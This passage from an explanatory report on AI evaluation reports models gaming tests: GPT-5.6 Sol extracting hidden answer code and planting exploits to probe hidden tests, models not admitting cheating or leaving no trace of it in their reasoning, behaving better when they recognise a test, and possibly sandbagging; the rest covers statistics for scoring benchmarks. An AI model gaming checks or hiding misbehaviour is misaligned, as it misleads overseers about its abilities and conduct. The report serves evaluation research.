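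The rates include unsuccessful attempts and come from a language model that read the runs. UK AISI treats them as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases, but they are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. If the monitor had the same error rates as the imaginary grader from earlier, which had 5% false positives and caught 80% of real cases, the true rate would be 3.7% instead of 7.8% for Mythos Preview, and 12.1% instead of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed.

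More capable models didn't cheat more often, which UK AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a trend.

Asking the models what they had done didn't work well as a check, because they didn't reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning, or "chain of thought", didn't work much better. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

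Evaluators therefore have to look at what the model did, which takes time. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the system of language-model reviewers the agency built to help search them for cheating.

### Three time horizons for one model

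Once evaluators find cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% (five out of seven) if the evaluators discard those runs.

METR (2026) faced this choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon from a curve fitted to the results, and it estimated Sol's in three ways.

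| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This gives the model no credit for ability it didn't demonstrate, but the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting the runs as successes treats finding a loophole as the same as doing the work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and it would also bias the result if the model cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do.

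The estimates differ so much partly because the suite contains few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. A few verdicts on those tasks can therefore shift the curve substantially.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol wasn't significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It also noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. That may help explain why Sol had the highest cheating rate in METR's tests but came second to GPT-5.4 in UK AISI's.

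### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can come from small clues. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, in which error messages revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only after the benchmark was in use.

Scanners can search transcripts for words such as "test", "scenario" or "roleplay", but a count of these words is a poor measure of how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. A model may write that a task looks artificial and then behave as it would have anyway. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it, much as Sol and Opus 4.7 often cheated without any sign of it in their reasoning. A better check is to run two versions of a task, one with clues that it is a test and one without. If a model misbehaves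 in 2% of runs with the clues and 10% without them, the 2% figure isn't a good guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

Awareness of being tested is most damaging to propensity evaluations, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. It needn't affect a capability score if the model still performs as well as it can. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test, as Claude did when it took the live internet for a simulation.

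Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. It lowers a capability score, so a dangerous model could pass for a harmless one. An open refusal like B4's is easy to find, but a sandbagging model would give a wrong answer while appearing to try. Evaluators might notice that it fails easy tasks and solves harder ones, or that its score jumps after a little extra training. Neither sign is conclusive, because ordinary models have uneven abilities and extra training can teach a model something new.

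It is also hard to know how well a detection method works, because measuring its sensitivity requires models known to be sandbagging. In December 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of ten methods, according to its *Blog*. The comparison used an "auditing game", in which one team prepares models that hide their abilities and another tries to identify them. A method that works on these models could still miss one that learned to sandbag in another way.

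There is stronger evidence that leading models recognise tests than that they deliberately fail them (sandbagging). METR observed that Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but it did not report sandbagging. It attributed Sol's unreliable time horizon to cheating, and the undesirable tendencies it described were cheating and concealing misbehaviour.

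METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training the model's reasoning to look good, monitored the model's use inside the company and told METR about the incidents it found, so METR thought worse tendencies would probably have been noticed too. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think pre-release tests can rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

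## How certain is a score? Errors, comparisons and small samples

Even with a perfect grader and an honest model, a score depends partly on luck. A team that tests a model on 100 tasks could have written a different 100, and the model might solve different tasks if it were run again. Statistics can estimate how far a score might move for these two reasons, but it can't correct for a badly chosen construct.

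### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar items. The score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the score the model would get on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. When each item is simply right or wrong, it is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

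The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of items solved and n is the number of items. A model that solves 60 of 100 items has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 points, either way, from about 50% to 70%. If the team repeated the test many times with fresh items from the same pool, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's score on the whole pool. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

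Some questions don't need an interval of this kind. For example, an evaluator can simply count how many of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős a model has solved. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the American standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a particular set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Safety evaluators usually care about generalized accuracy, because an attacker won't stick to the tasks in the benchmark. But they rarely draw their tasks at random from any larger set, so the interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks were chosen but not for the possibility that the tasks as a whole are unlike real attacks.

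### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Suppose that the 100 items are really 20 groups of five, with each group asking about the same computer program. A model that understands a program will tend to get all five of its questions right. The correlation between items in the same group, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. With m items in each group, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

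1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error rises from 4.9 points to 8.5, and the interval widens to about ±16.6 points, or 43% to 77%. The 100 items give about as much precision as 33 independent ones.

Miller recommends "clustered" standard errors, which estimate this effect from the results. For every pair of items in a group, the analyst multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score and adds the products to the variance. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%, so evaluators have to check each benchmark separately.

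Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of ignoring the groups. The mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each problem template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from it and looked at how much one model's score varied from set to set.

| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Share of ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
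| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 templates, one variant each | 2.7 | 99% |
| 20 templates, five variants each | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 templates, ten variants each | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about the same width throughout, so an analyst could not have told from the output that half of them were wrong.

Clustered methods are also less reliable when there are only a few groups. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to Miller's method, produced intervals that contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates, but 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 53% for 40 tasks from two of its 12 software projects, because two projects provide very little information about how much projects differ.

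Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier models' results on the same benchmark, or from a pilot study, and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage for average success rates to at least 93% on both benchmarks. It worked less well for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, where coverage was as low as 76%.

### Variation between items and between runs

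Repeating each item reduces one kind of luck but leaves the other. If a model attempts each of n items K times, the variance of its score is

(variance between items + variance between runs / K) / n

The variance between items reflects how much their difficulty differs. The variance between runs reflects how often the model succeeds on one attempt at an item and fails on the next. In an example from Miller, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the items. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

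| Design | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 items, once each | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 items, 4 times each | 400 | 3.5 |
| 100 items, 10 times each | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 400 items, once each | 400 | 2.5 |

With 100 items, the standard error cannot fall below 2.9 points, however many times each item is repeated. New items are therefore a better use of computing time than repeats, but a repeat only requires another run, while a new item may take an expert several days to write. A common mistake is to treat 1,000 runs on 100 items as 1,000 independent results. In this example, that would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct figure.

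Scores vary enough between runs to matter for published comparisons. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores for a single combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a developer runs its old and new models only once each, a reported improvement of two or three points may be due to chance alone.

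A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks words, and some evaluators set it to zero to try to remove this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers process requests in batches can change a word early in a run and lead the agent to act differently from then on. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the performance being measured. With one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

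Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature for this purpose. At temperature zero, a model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets right a true-or-false question that it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one that it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. This moves the variation from the runs, where repeats would average it out, to the items, where they can't. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests scoring the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, which removes the variation between runs.

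Evaluators sometimes run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores as their error bar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises Terminal-Bench for doing this, because it leaves out the variation between tasks. For example, ten DeepSWE-preview scores averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The ordinary standard error for that score on 500 tasks is 2.1 points, because it also accounts for the choice of tasks.

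### Comparing two models

Suppose that a second model, B, scores 66% on the same 100 items on which model A scored 60%. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a standard error for the difference of

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(4.9² + 4.7²) = 6.8 points

That would be correct if the models had attempted different items. Since they attempted the same ones, both will tend to solve the easy items and fail the hard ones, and an analyst can cancel out much of the variation in difficulty by comparing the models item by item. If r is the correlation between their results, the paired standard error is

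√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r at 0.5, this comes to 4.8 points. The 95% interval for B's lead is then −3 to +15 points, compared with −7 to +19 without pairing, and both intervals include a tie.

With a correlation of 0.5, both models solve about 51 of the items and both fail about 25. Only the other 24 distinguish between them, and B wins those by about 15 to 9. A fair coin tossed 24 times would give a split at least that uneven 31% of the time. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses the same reasoning.

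Wang, who works at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models to find out how much pairing helps in practice. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference was close to the standard error of one model's score, which is what a correlation of 0.5 would produce. After pairing, more of the remaining variation usually came from runs than from items, so repeating runs helps more in comparisons than for single scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level in an unpaired test. Pairing reduces that to about 8 points, and adding many runs per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

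Wang's data come from benchmarks with correct answers, so the rule of thumb may not hold for tests of propensities. Wang also didn't adjust for groups of related items. An outside analyst can pair results only if the developer publishes them item by item.

### How many items does a comparison need?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Evaluators commonly aim for 80%. For a paired comparison with a 5% false-positive rate, the number of items needed is

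n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the item-by-item differences and δ is the smallest gap the team wants to detect. In the example, V is 0.232 and δ is 0.06, so the team needs about 500 items. Without pairing, it would need about 1,000 for each model. With its current 100 items, the team has only a 24% chance of detecting a real six-point gap.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked a formula of this kind against real results from three pairs of models on a public leaderboard, with gaps of 6 to 10 points. It calculated how many items each pair would need for 80% power, then drew 1,000 random samples of that size for each pair. McNemar's test detected the gap 80–83% of the time.

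Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap between models would take 969 items, and recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. That calculation leaves out variation between runs. If the models attempt each item once and vary between runs as in Miller's other examples, detecting the gap would take about 3,900 items.

Few safety evaluations are nearly this large. With 71 hacking tasks, the number in UK AISI's transcript study, and one run per task, two models like A and B would have to differ by about 16 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using Miller's assumptions again, a team with 198 items can reduce the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5 by running each item ten times instead of once.

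### When the sample is small

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, but the average of only a few may not. If a model fails all ten of its attempts at a task, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team were certain the model could never succeed. If it solves 98 of 100 items, the interval extends above 100%.

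Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the alternatives on 80,000 simulated sets of results with between 3 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the normal "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. The methods that did better are easy to use, and the table shows the intervals they give for ten runs.

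| Successes in ten runs | Normal | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0–0% | 0–28% | 0–31% | 0–28% |
| 3 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 7–65% | 11–61% |
| 6 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 26–88% | 31–83% |

The exact interval contains every success rate that is compatible with the result. For three successes, it runs from 7% to 65%, because a model with a lower rate would have less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times, and a model with a higher rate would have less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer. The Wilson interval is an approximation that uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. The Bayesian interval comes from assuming that all success rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely, then updating on the results.

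Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. Someone who would rather overstate the uncertainty about a dangerous capability might still choose an exact interval. When the items came in groups, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because they drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they used other distributions, it generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. Their objection does not affect every result. For 60 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval is 50–69% and the normal interval is 50–70%. Miller's formulas work well for large benchmarks with middling scores, but tests of the most worrying capabilities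 tend to have few tasks and, at first, scores close to zero.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

"The Last Ones", a test built by UK AISI, is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from UK AISI, reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates are 7–65% and 26–88%, which overlap a great deal, so the doubling is only weak evidence that the newer version is better.

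Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. Together, the versions succeeded nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would split those nine successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time (p = 0.37), far above the usual 5% threshold.

A Bayesian comparison of the same counts gives about a 90% probability that the newer version has a higher success rate, however small the improvement, assuming that all rates were equally likely to begin with. Fisher's test instead measures how surprising the results would be if the success rate hadn't changed, and with only ten attempts per version, few results would be very surprising. A government deciding whether to warn companies about their network security might reasonably act on the 90% probability, while a scientist claiming to have measured an improvement should want more attempts. If the true rates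 were 30% and 60%, each version would need at least 40 attempts for 80% power to detect the difference.

Other evidence suggests the improvement is real. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* calls the newer version "much stronger" and the early one very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. GPT-5.5 and the early version each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

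Counting only complete successes also discards information. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing steps completed could detect smaller differences than comparing how many runs finished. The shaded bands on AISI's charts of these averages show the range from the lowest run to the highest, not a confidence interval. Adding runs narrows a confidence interval, but it can only widen that range or leave it unchanged. Since some models had five runs at the largest budget and others had ten, their bands aren't directly comparable.

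All of these calculations concern one network, The Last Ones. A hundred more attempts would establish how often the model can take it over, but would give almost no information about how the model would do against a different company's network.

Zero successes are harder to interpret than they look. If a model fails all ten attempts, the largest success rate that remains plausible is the one at which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

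(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 26%

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the team can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below 26%. After 30 straight failures the bound falls to about 10%, and after 300 to about 1%. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but an attacker who made 100 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

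### Many comparisons, and deciding on the analysis first

A 5% false-positive rate applies to one test. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still show a "significant" difference on average. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 45 tests, the p-value must be below 0.0011 instead of 0.05, and the comparison of A and B would need about 1,090 items instead of 500. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a free software package that widens the intervals when someone compares several systems, so that the stated confidence level applies to all the intervals together. The package also groups statistically tied systems into "rank bands".

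Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard, but a safety team might prefer a few false alarms to missing a model's new ability to attack networks. The team can leave its first round of tests uncorrected, then use fresh items to retest any result that looks alarming.

Picking the best of several results causes a similar problem. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 100 items and each prompt would score 60% in the long run. If the results correlate at 0.5, the best of the ten will score about 65% on average. A reader who sees only that score will think the team found a better prompt.

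Evaluators can also mislead themselves when they choose the analysis after seeing the results. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours across three ways of treating cheating. A team that hadn't chosen one beforehand could easily find reasons to prefer the number it had hoped for. Before the first run, it is safer to write down the main measure, the comparisons, how items will be grouped, how cheating and refusals will be treated, and when data collection will stop. UK AISI's practice of approving a draft report before testing begins serves the same purpose.

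Deciding in advance matters especially for claims that nothing has changed. A developer might want to show that an update hasn't made its model more dangerous, but failing to find a significant difference doesn't show this, as the ten attempts on The Last Ones illustrate. The team has to state the largest change it would consider negligible, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of five points, the comparison of A and B supports neither a difference nor equivalence. Even if both models had scored exactly 60%, the team would have needed about 370 items to call them equivalent.

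*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind to test whether a model's tendencies have shifted. It also runs the analysis on two samples from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm. Because it asks each question in several paraphrases, it resamples whole questions rather than individual wordings. It cites a study by Messing which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the published ones.

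A team can change its planned analysis if it runs into a problem it didn't anticipate, such as a task that turns out to be impossible or a model that cheats in a way nobody thought of. But it should report the result it had planned to calculate next to the new one, so that readers can judge how much the change mattered.

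## Statistical models that combine items, runs and systems

A plain average can depend heavily on how many items of each kind a team wrote. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items, of which it solved about 47%, and 6,768 reasoning items, of which it solved about 84%. The average over all the items is 78% because there were about five times as many reasoning items. If the two item counts were swapped and the success rates stayed the same, the average would be about 53%.

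Averages also ignore useful information. If a model has attempted thousands of items in four areas of hacking and only ten in a fifth, its results in the first four are evidence about the fifth. If twenty other models have attempted the same items, their results show which items are hard. Statistical models can combine this evidence, but they require more assumptions than an average does.

### Building a hierarchical model

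HiBayES is UK AISI's method, with accompanying software, for analysing runs that sit within tasks and tasks that sit within domains. The analyst builds the statistical model in steps, starting with the likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible result for a given success rate. For pass-or-fail items it is the binomial distribution:

successes in domain j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

Here n_j is the number of items in the domain and p_j is the AI model's success rate there.

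The second step is to convert the success rate p to log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. On this scale, the analyst can add up the effects of different factors without getting a rate below 0% or above 100%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%.

The analyst then writes the log-odds as a sum:

log-odds = overall level + effect of the domain + effect of the task

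If the overall level is 0.5, the coding domain contributes −0.8 and a hard task contributes −1.0, the total is −1.3, which corresponds to a success rate of 21%. The analyst can add terms for different AI models or for how long a model may reason.

The analyst then sets the priors, which describe the values they consider plausible before seeing the results. HiBayES assumes the domain effects follow a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the data. If the domains are similar, the estimate for a domain with few runs moves strongly towards the overall average, but if they differ a lot, each estimate stays close to the domain's own results. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

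Suppose an AI model's success rates across domains average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a new domain, it succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0% and 100%, the earlier knowledge is equivalent to 24 extra runs with 12 successes. The pooled estimate for the new domain is (12 + 8) / (24 + 10), or 59%. With 800 successes in 1,000 runs, the estimate would be 79%, because the new runs would far outnumber the 24 extra ones.

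With few runs, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the standard deviation is 20 points instead of 10, the estimate after ten runs rises from 59% to 70%, while the estimate after 1,000 runs changes by less than a point. In two of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that favours a spread between domains of around 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 points near a 50% success rate. They call their priors mildly informative, and with thousands of items the priors had little effect on the results. But if an analyst fixed the spread at 0.1, eight successes in ten runs would raise the estimate from 50% to only about 51%.

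That could be a serious mistake in a safety evaluation, because a model may be far better at one kind of hacking than at others. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking beforehand that results simulated from the priors look plausible. Reporting the raw counts and the estimates under a wider prior would also help.

In the last step, the analyst compares several versions of the statistical model. HiBayES uses a measure called WAIC, which estimates how well each version would predict new results and penalises versions flexible enough to fit noise.

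### How HiBayES compares with conventional methods

HiBayES gave 95% intervals of 44–49% for Claude's coding score and 83–85% for its reasoning score. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the same counts are about 44–50% and 83–85%, so the two methods give nearly the same result with this much data. Luettgau and colleagues say that the conventional error bars were misleadingly narrow, but they compared their 95% intervals with single standard errors.

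They disagree about the overall score. HiBayES put it midway between the two domain scores rather than at 78%, with an interval wide enough to cover both. An analyst could get nearly the same figure by averaging the domain scores, but a sensible error bar would be harder to calculate. Neither method can determine whether coding and reasoning should count equally.

In a second example, Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. Conventional t-tests showed GPT-4o to be significantly better on two of them, and HiBayES gave similar differences. The HiBayES intervals on the coding benchmark DS-1000 were 47–53% for GPT-4o and 34–40% for Claude. On the reading benchmark BoolQ, they were 80–83% for GPT-4o and 75–78% for Claude. Luettgau and colleagues see an advantage in HiBayES showing the size of each gap, but an ordinary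 confidence interval for the difference also shows it.

The third example used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten runs of each task per setup. Agents usually passed all attempts at a task or failed all of them, so the results were less mixed than a binomial model predicts. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted the data better according to WAIC. Its estimates indicated that more reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not clearly on hard ones.

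Luettgau and colleagues particularly recommend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They tested this on the GAIA example, but that dataset had 11,650 runs, even though each task had only ten, and they didn't run a t-test on it for comparison. Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues provide better support, because only a Bayesian model that accounted for groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

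In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two AI models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe with small samples. Suppose two models each succeed in 5 of 10 runs. With a flat prior, both intervals run from 23% to 77%, but the true success rates could plausibly differ by more than 30 points. The analyst should instead use the interval for the difference in success rates, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B.

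### Finding the sources of variation

NIST's report on statistical models, AI 800-3, recommends a generalized linear mixed model, which is closely related to HiBayES. Both use log-odds and treat the items as draws from a larger population. In tests on 22 language models, NIST found that this approach gave scores similar to ordinary averages, with narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

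The approach also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. NIST compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the table task, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore help more on the logic task, while adding new questions would help more on the table task.

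Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, extends this idea to any number of sources. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, classical test theory has a single error term, while generalizability theory divides the error among sources such as raters, items and occasions. A simplified version for AI models scored by language-model graders is

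G = V_systems / (V_systems + V_items / number of items + V_graders / number of graders)

V_systems is the variance between the AI models' true scores. V_items reflects how much the models' relative performance changes from item to item, and V_graders how much it changes from grader to grader. G runs from 0, when the score differences are all noise, to 1, when they are all real. With variances of 25, 1,600 and 9 squared percentage points, the results are as follows.

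| Items | Graders | G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.84 |

With one grader, G cannot exceed 0.74 however many items the team adds, because a grader that favours certain models does so on every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives this kind of ceiling and calls adding items to overcome it "futile". A team can plan an evaluation by estimating the variances in a pilot study, then working out which design gives the best precision for its budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this method to items, prompt wordings and repeats. It advises using the results as a diagnosis rather than a mechanical rule, because they depend on which prompts and graders the pilot included.

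Testing only a few AI models leaves uncertainty that more runs can't remove. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three kinds of scaffold, for a total of 60,112 scored runs. The estimated reliability of a single combined safety score was G = 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be nearly useless or very good. Six models provide only five independent comparisons, so the true variance between models could be about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. Several models from one company would provide less information than their number suggests, because they tend to share training data and methods.

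A factor that explains little of the variance overall can also have large effects on particular models. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But one scaffold, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. Someone deploying one of those models needs the result for that model and scaffold.

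### Deciding when to stop

Most teams decide before testing how many times to run each item. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a UK AISI tool that monitors uncertainty during an evaluation and stops testing when further runs would add little information. It uses a hierarchical model like those in HiBayES and applies its stopping rules both to individual items and to whole groups of them.

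The main rule in optstop ends sampling once the Bayesian interval is narrower than a limit set by the user. With a limit of 5 points, the score is precise to within 2.5 points either way. The other rule ends sampling when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that evaluators can learn nothing more from the data at this point, which is too strong. Each extra run makes little difference, but going from 800 runs to 2,000 would normally still narrow an interval by over a third.

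A team that repeatedly checks an ordinary significance test and stops as soon as it sees p < 0.05 will produce far more than 5% false positives. Bayesian conclusions depend on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping. Stopping when the estimate is precise also gives a team less opportunity to stop at a result it likes.

Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. The shortened evaluations gave scores within 2.2 points of the full ones, and within 0.6 points on average. An evaluation with fewer planned runs would leave less to save. The nine settings used question-answering and writing benchmarks, so they don't show how much the tool would save on long agent tasks, where each run is expensive.

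Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. For a model that fails every time, a simple calculation with a flat prior gives an interval 5 points wide after about 70 runs and 1 point wide after about 350. But a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 70% chance of failing 350 times in a row. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger the multiplier, which Pilditch tested separately.

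The order of the items also matters, because if a benchmark starts with its easy items and the evaluation stops halfway, the score will be too high. Inspect can shuffle the items, but doesn't by default. Even when the evaluation is set up correctly, a narrow interval may miss the true value. In one set of simulations, Pilditch found that intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A team can try optstop in "shadow mode", which completes every planned run and reports where optstop would have stopped.

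### Item response theory

An AI model that solves 60% of a hard test may be more capable than one that solves 80% of an easy test. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its common two-parameter form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or AI model and b is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. For an AI model with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0 and a = 1.5, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. If the item's difficulty were 2 instead, the chance would be 18%.

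Software estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulties and discriminations together, by finding the values that best explain which models solved which items. Two models can then be placed on one scale without having taken the same test, provided that enough other models connect the tests by having taken more than one of them.

Evaluators can also use the formula to choose which items to run. An item's information, which measures how much it improves the estimate of θ, is a² × P × (1 − P). With a = 1.5, this is 0.56 for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, but 0.0055 for a model four units above it. A hundred items that easy would improve the estimate about as much as one well-matched item. Pilditch cites a method that uses such a calculation to cut the number of items by up to 90%. The method needs items whose difficulty is already known, which a new safety test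 may not have.

Human judgments of difficulty may be a poor substitute for statistical estimates. NIST's difficulty estimates for the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the science benchmark GPQA, were only weakly related to the labels the question writers assigned. The writers may have misjudged the questions, or people and language models may find different questions hard.

Evaluators often have results from only a few dozen AI models, whereas a school exam may have thousands of candidates. If half of those models come from one company and share a weakness, an item that exposes it will look harder than it is for the other models.

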